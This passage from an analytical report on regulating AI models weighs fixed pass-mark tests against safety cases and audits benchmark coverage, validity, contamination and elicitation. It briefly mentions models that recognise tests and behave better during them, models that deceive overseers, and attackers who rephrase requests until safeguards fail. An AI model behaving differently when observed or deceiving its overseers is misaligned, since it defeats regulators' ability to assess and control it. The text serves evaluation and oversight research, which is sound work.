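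But scores alone don't settle whether a regulator should approve a model. If a new model does better than its predecessor on 30 measures and worse on four, the company will emphasize the 30, and the regulator still has to work out whether the four matter more.

Many scores are also only loosely connected to harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, found that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass or fail rate. These benchmarks treat the observed rate as a reliable probability and ignore how severe the harm would be. Under such a benchmark, a model that tells an offensive joke in 1% of its answers can score the same as a model that gives usable instructions for nerve gas in 1%. A regulator would learn little from more scores of this kind.

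Supporters of broad measurement can reply that somebody has to choose a limit under every system. In a fixed-test standard, a committee chose it, possibly years earlier, when it knew less about the models. China's 90% pass mark, for example, is a decision about how many bad answers the public should tolerate. With broad measurement, the regulator knows more when it decides, but it is also under pressure because the product is finished and the company loses money every day it waits. An independent regulator can probably resist that pressure, but a weak one may do better with an outdated limit.

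Another practical advantage of broad measurement is that a government can require it before anyone knows what score is safe. Schuett and colleagues think that reporting rules can already be quite specific, because the information governments should ask for is relatively clear and companies have reasons to withhold some of it. A regulator could order every developer to report its model's success rate on the practice server, in the same format, years before experts agree on a limit.

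### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Rushby observes in *Safety Cases for Certification* that all assurance rests on an argument, but a standard usually lists the evidence a company must produce without stating that argument. One of his examples is a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program's code. A high figure might be meant to show that the testing was good or that the engineers wrote good requirements. If the standard doesn't specify which, an engineer who wants to replace the measure with a better one can't tell what the replacement has to show.

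*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* treats a standard as a generic safety case, an argument that a professional committee works out in discussion for a whole class of systems but generally does not record. In an actual safety case, the company writes down the argument for one system, and others can challenge it.

A safety argument tailored to one system matters most when systems differ. In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that each installation's operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. Britain adopted the recommendation. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* traces how the country's offshore rules developed.

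Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the new system at the British regulator in the 1990s, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that detailed rules could never have kept up with the technology, and that even platforms of the same type usually differ in design and equipment. Detailed rules can also backfire. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes a regulation that seemed sensible but proved counterproductive, because concentrating the available water where it mattered would have worked much better.

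It is hard to tell whether safety cases have prevented another Piper Alpha. Zotov writes that major accidents used to recur in the North Sea but have stopped since the change to safety cases. That is encouraging, but disasters on this scale are rare, and the industry changed in other ways during the same years. A 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, quoted by Wilkinson, found good support for the view that the regime improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The findings on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These are opinions about how companies work, and they don't show how many accidents the regime prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) concede that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases.

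Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter, because the United States is a poor example of a country that does without safety cases. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, a national commission recommended that the United States adopt them, and the government chose a different kind of management rule. But the National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) points out that US officials had long used a process quite similar to a safety case to approve plans for deepwater operations.

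### Nimrod and Leveson's criticism

A safety case can also become the form-filling that critics fear from fixed tests. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for 30 years. The contractor left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence's project team still signed off the work. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* quotes the review as saying that a "culture of paper safety" had developed.

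Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, drew heavily on the Nimrod in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), a critique of the method as a whole. Her main concern was confirmation bias. An engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may overlook evidence that it isn't. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

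*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) acknowledges the criticism and argues that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe. People writing a safety case can also record every doubt about the argument and how they resolved it. This would at least have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to miss.

Leveson also objects to safety cases that engineers write after finishing the design, when a newly discovered hazard is expensive to remove. Zotov describes a better practice in offshore oil, where operators begin the case at the design stage and change the design in response to the first hazard analysis. AI developers would find this harder to do, because dangerous abilities can emerge unpredictably during training, after the developer has spent most of the money.

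The most quoted claim in Leveson's paper is that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that the paper gives no source for this and that published North Sea data don't support it. But those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases were introduced, so they can't show what effect the change had, and neither side has good data on the question.

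Wilkinson has a stronger answer on confirmation bias. Britain and Australia rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously, and they give it enough status and pay to attract capable people. Wilkinson helped set up both countries' systems and so isn't neutral, but anyone can check whether a regulator has such staff. A government that requires safety cases without paying for reviewers is likely to get cases like the Nimrod's.

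AI regulators could easily end up there, as the call for more safety staff at the EU's AI Office suggests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that the safety cases now under discussion for frontier AI differ significantly from the methods of older industries, which makes them less effective. The paper still sketches a safety case for AI along traditional lines, covering two dangers, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that deceives its overseers.

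Part of the dispute is over which older industry makes the best comparison. Leveson discusses US nuclear submarines, and Wilkinson objects that detailed rules work there because one navy runs a fairly uniform fleet with only a few classes of boat. Advanced AI resembles both the submarines and North Sea oil platforms. A handful of companies build models in broadly similar ways, and assessors can run the same hacking test on all of them. But customers use the models in more ways than anyone uses an oil platform. This favours uniform tests of what models can do and separate arguments about how people will use them.

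### When a rule should be specific

Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a scale, with "drive no faster than 70 miles per hour" near the specific end and "drive at a reasonable speed" near the other. They place each requirement on the scale separately instead of choosing one level of specificity for all of them.

The regulator first sets a limit on how specific the requirement should be. If people understand the risk poorly, or don't know what behaviour would reduce it, a detailed rule will probably miss its target and a principle is better. A strong need for legal certainty favours a detailed rule, and a conflict between the firms' interests and the public's usually does too.

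The next step is to decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a standards body should fill in the details. That depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need updating, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether the body that delegates the work can supervise the result.

For model evaluations, the answers in 2024 favoured a principle. The risks were changing fast, and experts had no agreed best practice for testing. *Elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test, was a particular obstacle. The best method can differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff know most about it. Schuett and colleagues describe three possible versions of the rule:

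- The loosest would require companies to use "adequate" methods of testing.
- A slightly tighter one would name the types of ability to test, involve independent outsiders and require companies to take the results into account when they decide on release.
- The tightest would prescribe a detailed testing regime.

They wanted even voluntary standards to stay close to the loosest version for the time being. The EU's Code of Practice has since gone a little beyond the middle version by also suggesting how long testing should take, but it still lets the developer choose the tests.

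The same questions point to a pass mark for China's chatbot rules, because officials there know which answers they don't want and an assessor can recognise an unwanted answer by reading it.

The framework is less useful where a company's interests conflict with the public's. The company can't be relied on to interpret a principle generously, but it will also look for loopholes in a detailed rule. Schuett and colleagues leave open which danger is greater and recommend close supervision. Without supervision, loose rules can fail badly. According to The Regulatory Review, New Zealand's flexible approach to building regulation contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings.

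Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their advice. The most doubtful, though plausible, is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. A reviewer can find a hole in an argument without being able to produce a better one, but the Nimrod project team had an independent adviser and still accepted a file with most of its hazards unresolved. A regulator that can't tell a good argument from a bad one may be safer with a test result it can check against a number. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

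They also expect AI rules to become more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise. US nuclear regulation, by contrast, began with detailed requirements, which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and moved towards principles from the 1990s.

### Fixed tests as a minimum

Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended using both detailed rules and safety cases, as Wilkinson points out, and Britain did so. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) likewise advises regulators to look for a design or combination of designs that suits the problem, the industry and their own capacity.

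For AI, a regulator could set fixed tests as a minimum and also require a safety case for any model that passes. A model that took control of the practice server in 20 or more of its 100 attempts would be rejected, however persuasive its developer's argument. A model that succeeded in 19 would only qualify for review. Its developer would report the score in a prescribed format, alongside the scores of its earlier models. The developer would then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable despite the narrow margin, the better tools that customers may have and the dangers that the tests don't cover. Even if the model passed the hacking test, the developer would still have to address biological risks.

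Only a few tests belong in the minimum. Judging by the framework's questions, a test should be included if experts understand the danger and agree on what a bad result looks like. Coglianese and Crum give an example that might qualify, a rule requiring a chatbot to respond with information about a crisis line when a user asks for self-harm instructions. They see no conflict between a few such rules and a general duty to manage risk.

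Even with this combination, an overworked regulator may start to treat passing the minimum tests as sufficient, because reviewing a safety case is slow, while a test result is quick to check and easy to show to a minister. The law could guard against this by giving a pass no legal effect on its own and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for accepting each safety case. Outsiders could then at least see whether the regulator was using the same wording every time.

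The regulator also needs a policy for failing scores, because sometimes the test will be at fault. For example, the practice server might have an accidental weakness that no real network shares. Letting the developer argue for an exception would make the minimum score negotiable, but refusing could block a safe model. The history of the airbag test suggests correcting the test for everyone and running it again. This delays the developer by some weeks but avoids giving any company a private exception.

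Not every product needs both a fixed test and a safety case. Schuett and colleagues would reserve the demanding regime for developers of frontier AI, which can handle the work and the uncertainty. A fixed test may be enough for a small company that sells a narrow tool, if customers notice and report the tool's failures. A compulsory safety case would mostly add paperwork for such a company.

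## Checking what the tests cover and whether they measure it

A minimum set of tests protects the public only if the tests cover the right dangers and can detect them. An assessor can check both in a developer's safety file before working out how much any score proves. *Coverage* is the share of relevant risks and conditions that the tests examine. *Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. Either can be poor even if every number in the file is correct.

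### Finding the empty rows

The coverage check starts with a table of the risks the approval must address, with one risk per row. The assessor should write this list before reading the file, because a list written afterwards tends to match whatever tests the developer ran. For a model under the EU's Code of Practice, the first four rows are the risks that every signatory must assess. The assessor should also record in each row who might cause the harm, with what tools and in which languages.

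The assessor then puts each test in the row it provides evidence about. This means reading the questions, since almost anything can go under the title "safety benchmark". Of the 210 safety benchmarks that *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviews, only 72 explicitly specify the risks they cover. Finally, the assessor marks the rows that are empty or only partly filled. For an invented model, the result might look like this:

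| Risk | Tests in the file | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 100 attempts on the practice server | Partly covered: one server with one known flaw |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions on virology | Partly covered: knowledge of one field, no practical help |
| Harmful manipulation | Questions about common misconceptions | Empty: nothing on persuading people |
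| Loss of control | None | Empty |

The file does not contain enough evidence about the two empty rows, however good the scores are elsewhere. A fixed list of tests would count both rows as passes.

A list of risks can't include those that nobody has thought of. In the review, 170 of the 210 benchmarks test for familiar risks with triggers chosen in advance, and another 33 are designed to find new forms of familiar risks. Only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody foresaw. An assessor can add a row for open-ended searching, such as red-teaming without a script, and ask how much of it the developer did.

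Two rows with equal scores can also represent very different amounts of exposure. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of the test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. The review suggests multiplying the share of requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real chatbot conversations. With the review's inputs, this gives about 11 answered requests per million for self-harm and about 9,000 per million for sexual content. The review prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. Frequency alone shouldn't decide which row matters most, since some answers do far more harm than others.

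### Bench-2-CoP and the EU's list of risks

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did a coverage check on 194,955 benchmark questions. They read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find out which benchmarks the companies reported, and chose five popular ones:

- MMLU, on academic and professional knowledge
- Big Bench Hard, on difficult reasoning
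- CommonsenseQA, on common sense
- TruthfulQA, on popular misconceptions
- BBQ, on social bias

They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, to see whether it would match the EU's concerns better. They left out tests of coding and mathematics. MMLU supplied 59% of the questions.

The Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies that can contribute to serious risks. There were too many questions to sort by hand, so Prandi and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identify which of these 22 categories each question tests. To check its work, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, better than the two other models they tried.

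| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Pursuing goals harmfully or seeking power | 15 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
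| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

One question can count in several categories, and even the large question counts overstate how well a category is covered. MMLU accounts for most of the hallucination questions because Prandi and colleagues treat a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although the model may not know the answer. BBQ supplies 96.4% of the bias questions, so almost everything these benchmarks show about bias depends on one team's definition of it.

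Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the Code's four main dangers. By their count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation and only 0.4% to loss of control. These percentages depend heavily on their judgement, because the Code doesn't specify which categories contribute to which danger. For example, they counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation, though only 642 questions, or 0.3%, are about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

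The study covers only public benchmarks, but developers also run confidential tests and hire outside evaluators such as METR. Its six benchmarks also leave out SecureBio, a test that the companies' documents listed and that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. The figure of 17 therefore doesn't measure how much those companies tested for biological weapons.

The other limit is the classifier. A proportional sample of 597 questions would be unlikely to include any of the 17 on weapons, so the kappa values show that Gemini recognised common categories well but reveal little about rare ones. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain zeros even if the classifier made a reasonable number of errors. That is plausible, since an exam question about history or chemistry is unlikely to test whether a model can hide its actions from its supervisors.

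The study is strong evidence against building a fixed-test standard out of famous benchmarks, because the standard would have no tests for the EU's most serious concerns. It can't show that any particular developer's Model Report has the same gaps. The AI Office could check by repeating the study with the tests in that report, which would contain far fewer than 194,955 questions.

### What 445 benchmarks were meant to measure

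A row that lists a test may still lack useful evidence, because the test may measure something else. In the validity check, the assessor traces the steps from a score to the claim based on it. The assessor asks which ability the developer wants to know about, whether the task requires that ability and little else, whether the scoring detects success, and whether the conclusion goes beyond what the task can show. For example, success on the practice server shows that a model can exploit one known flaw, but neither success nor failure there shows whether the model could break into a defended network.

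*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that their creators often skip parts of this work. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out those on other subjects, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, they answered a fixed set of questions about the quality being measured, the task, the scoring and the conclusions.

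Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has many possible meanings. So about six in ten benchmarks had either no definition or a disputed one. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a regulator can't tell whether a difference between two models is more than sampling error.

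Taking test questions from a convenient source can distort a test without anyone noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Similarly, a hacking test taken from beginners' exercises might not predict what a model can do to a company's network.

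Usually only one expert judged each article in the review. When two experts judged the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.524), so the review's shares are approximate. The conferences it drew on also leave out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. Safety files may rely on those benchmarks, which could be better or worse than the academic ones.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies and found similar problems. They chose studies that criticised benchmarks, so the review can't show how common the flaws are. But they point out that the AI Act relies on benchmarks, including to decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An invalid benchmark could therefore affect which duties a developer has before anybody examines its safety file.

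### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

A benchmark can also be valid when it appears and lose its value later. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, tests whether models can repair software. Its 500 problems come from real fault reports in 12 public Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code, and writes a repair. Software tests that the model can't see then check whether the repair works. Three engineers independently reviewed each problem before release. Developers widely used the score to advertise new models.

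In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes *contamination*, which means that test questions or answers have got into a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official repairs. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification code to write out the repair with the correct line numbers. Contamination can happen without cheating, because the problems come from public code and developers train their models on such code.

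OpenAI also found faulty grading. It examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so working repairs failed. OpenAI chose these problems because models struggled with them, so the rate across all 500 problems is probably much lower.

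The flaws help to explain why progress seemed to slow. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but there is less room for improvement than that score suggests. The flawed problems number 82 (59.4% of 138), about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair problem and none of the flawed ones would score only about 84%. To go much higher, it would need to guess the hidden requirements or remember them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

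Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Lenient grading may partly explain this, because engineers found that some tests accepted incomplete repairs.

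The direction of such errors matters to a regulator. Overly strict grading on a hacking test makes a model look less able than it is, which could lead the regulator to approve it wrongly. Contamination makes the model look more able, so it would be more likely to lead the regulator to reject it wrongly. These risks are reversed in a test of good behaviour, where a model that has trained on the exact requests it should refuse may pass and then answer similar requests from real users. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats worn-out benchmarks as a threat to regulation, since a model approved on one may pose different risks from those its score implies.

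Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and checking regularly for contamination. A regulator also has to pay for audits. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. Those tasks involved computer code, where it is relatively easy to check whether an answer works. An audit of questions on biological weapons would need experts who are harder to find.

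### Scores that a useless model can earn

An assessor can catch some bad scoring with little effort by testing a dummy that has no skill. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In a test of airline bookings, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks.

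Caban argues that errors at different stages of an evaluation multiply. If the tasks preserve 70% of the information an evaluator wants, the simulated users 80% and the grading 75%, then only

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.42$$

or 42% is left. These percentages are illustrative, and the formula assumes that the errors are independent. Caban calls it a heuristic and could not measure the validity of the grading for any of the five set-ups examined. The practical lesson is modest but useful: an audit of the questions alone isn't enough.

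The choice of metric can also reward a dummy. R-Judge, a test of whether models recognise danger, shows them 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

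$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} = 0.690$$

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the dummy outscored five of the 21 real models they tested, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records would give the dummy only 0.5. China's bank of questions that a chatbot should answer guards against the same kind of trick.

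### When the wording changes the result

A model's answer can depend on punctuation, capital letters or the sentence that introduces a request. People often put the effect on refusals at 5 to 20%, but some accounts overstate the finding. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes leading language models as switching between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20%, and treats this as definitive proof that benchmarks can certify unsafe systems.

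The figure comes from an experiment in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025). They took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways without changing its meaning. They gave all the versions to 11 models and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 answers was a refusal. This gave each model 20 safety scores, one for each style of wording. For most models, the best and worst scores were at least 5 percentage points apart. The largest gap, for Mixtral 8x7B, reached 20 points.

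The range describes variation in a model's overall score, not the share of requests on which the model switched between answering and refusing. That share could be larger, because a new wording may turn some refusals into answers and some answers into refusals, and these changes cancel out in the total. The range is also the gap between the highest and lowest of 20 scores, so part of it is chance. But statistical tests found a significant difference in a median of 11 out of 45 pairwise comparisons, many more than chance would produce. The 11 models were openly available and had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and none was among the most capable of its time. The experiment therefore shows that the problem exists, but not how large it is in today's leading models.

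Even 5 points can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a rule requires a model to refuse 95% of harmful requests, and the model refuses 97% in one wording and 92% in another. The developer can report the first result truthfully. Running that version a thousand times won't reveal the problem, as a simplified formula from Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, makes clear:

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

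Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is the result the tester wants to know, $s(x_i)$ is the shift caused by the wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Repeating a question in the same wording averages out the random error but not the shift. To remove the shift, a tester has to use many wordings and assume that together they represent the ways people would naturally ask. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question.

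A regulator could ask for both the average result over 20 wordings of a request and the worst result. The average better reflects what ordinary users will experience, but the worst matters more if someone is trying to misuse the model, because that person can keep rephrasing the request until it works.

### Safetywashing

Some safety scores are hard to interpret because they mostly track how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in general capability as gains in safety. The paper combines 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary capability tests, in areas such as mathematics and common sense, into one capability score per model. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. That score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

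They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to get worse safety scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
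| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

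The ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability.

A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general capability. More capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which would benefit users. But a regulator who already knows how capable a model is learns little from such a score, and a developer can announce progress on safety whenever it trains a bigger model. That model may also be more useful to criminals, as the result for biological weapons suggests. A close link with general capability is not a defect in a test for a dangerous ability, such as WMDP, which counts knowledge as unsafe and so gives more capable models worse scores by design.

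Later research partly supports the claim. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping some that were saturated or sensitive to answer format. Two tests that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order, but they often didn't. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. Refusal tests were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a pattern that general capability doesn't explain.

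BBQ, a bias benchmark, is the clearest case of a misleading label. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. If BBQ is the only test in the "bias" row, an assessor should mark the row as partly covered at best.

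Desai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from weak correlations, because bias may have several separate parts and two good tests of it could therefore disagree. They also didn't remove the influence of general capability before comparing the benchmarks. Their results were similar for models from before and after October 2024, so the pattern doesn't seem to depend on one generation of models.

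Wang and colleagues found that the link with capability can depend on the metric. On R-Judge, ranking models by F1 gave a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but ranking them by correctly recognised safe records gave only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 for their first nine models, so a correlation based on a few models can shrink sharply when researchers add more.

They also report a result that suggests the opposite of safetywashing. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The safest of 18 models on that test was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did badly on two other safety tests. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusing from failing, so the model may have looked safe partly because it couldn't finish the tasks. If so, a more capable successor could complete more of the harmful tasks even if it refused just as often. A regulator can check for this by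 asking for refusals and failed attempts to be reported separately.

### Whether a test before release can ever be enough

Stanovsky and colleagues think that better benchmarks won't solve the regulator's problem. They argue that governments wrongly treat benchmarks like crash tests. Engineers understand the physical causes of a crash test's result, so they can say that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models. A model may do well on a benchmark by using a *shortcut*, a pattern in the questions that has little to do with the task. Researchers don't know which variables determine a model's answers, so they can't say how far its good behaviour extends beyond the test. On this view, no test before release can guarantee safety, and regulators who approve models by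 benchmark will certify unsafe ones.

This is a good argument against calling a model "safe" because it passed, but a regulator doesn't need a guarantee of safety. Crash tests never provided one either, as the deaths from early airbags showed. A regulator can instead use a bound, for example that at most one ordinary request in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer, with a stated level of confidence. A tester can estimate this rate without knowing why the model behaves as it does, provided that the test requests are a random sample of the requests people will make. Medical regulators use similar reasoning when they approve a drug that worked in trials, even if nobody fully understands how it works. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes this kind of statistical certification for AI, and says that no major regulatory framework specifies an acceptable level of risk.

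A bound on the rate of harmful answers is most useful for harm that arises in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but it no longer applies once people start using the model differently. It is much less useful against attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, an attacker who can send 10,000 may easily get one. The bound also fails if the model detects the test and behaves better than usual.

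Tests of ability avoid part of the objection. If a model takes control of the practice server, testers don't need a theory of deep learning to conclude that it can. If it fails, the conclusion is weaker, because the testers may not have drawn out its full ability. Tests are therefore better at proving danger than at proving safety. Stanovsky and colleagues' own experiment depends on this difference, because it used a benchmark to show that models could be less safe than a single score suggested.

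Their alternative to benchmarks sets requirements according to how a model is used. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, would require human oversight and audits of what the system actually does. Low-risk uses, such as summarising documents, would require warnings to users. A doctor who reviews each diagnosis can catch errors that no benchmark predicted. But one general-purpose model may have both high-risk and low-risk uses, and oversight by the user can't work if the user is the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon won't report a harmful answer, so for that risk imperfect tests before release are among the few sources of evidence available in time.

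## Checking whether the model was tested at full strength

A model may fail to take control of the practice server because it lacks the skill, or because its testers gave it poor instructions and stopped too soon, and its score would be the same in both cases. Criminals who use the model after release can improve on the testers' set-up, so a regulator has to find out how hard the testers tried before relying on a low score. Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, because some models recognise a test and may behave better during it.

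### What elicitation involves

Testers begin with the prompt. A model told only to break into a server may give up when its first idea fails, but it may keep going and succeed if the prompt also advises it to work through the likely flaws. A model that works as an agent also needs tools and a *scaffold*, software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. A skilled model can fail if its scaffold is poorly designed.

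The number of attempts matters because an attacker can keep trying and sees at once when an attempt has worked. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Model B, which passed with 19 successes in 100, would get in at least once in ten attempts about 88% of the time, and model A, with 5 successes in 100, about 40% of the time. The original scores are correct, but a reader who assumes a single attempt will underestimate what a criminal who keeps trying could do.

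The computing budget limits how much text a model can read and write while it works on a problem. If the budget runs out, testers can't tell whether the model would have succeeded with a larger one. Testers can also train the model further, on similar problems or to stop it from refusing requests. Criminals can do the same with an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for tests of what such models could do after someone retrains them to cause harm.

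An assessor can't judge a low score without knowing each of these choices:

| Choice | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full instructions, and whether the testers adapted them to this model |
| Tools | The scaffold and every tool, including any internet access |
| Attempts | How many, and whether the score is an average or counts the best attempt |
| Computing budget | The limit, and whether scores were still rising at that limit |
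| Further training | What the testers trained the model to do, or that they did no training |
| Safeguards | Which filters were on, and whether the model had training to refuse |

*Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for a standard reporting format, found that most of the evaluation reports it examined did not state the testers' level and type of access to the model.

Developers can fairly object that testers could always put more work into elicitation. With enough experts and computing power, a test measures the experts' skill as much as the model's. Under the EU's Code of Practice, testers should match what likely misusers could elicit, which gives them a stopping point, but that point depends on the danger. A lone novice might have a few weeks and an ordinary subscription, while a government's hackers can build their own scaffold and pay for thousands of attempts. The report should therefore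 also state which misuser the testers had in mind.

### When a second test gave a higher score

The clearest examples involve models that newer ones replaced long ago. Stein-Perlman (2025) collected several in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of the safety reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

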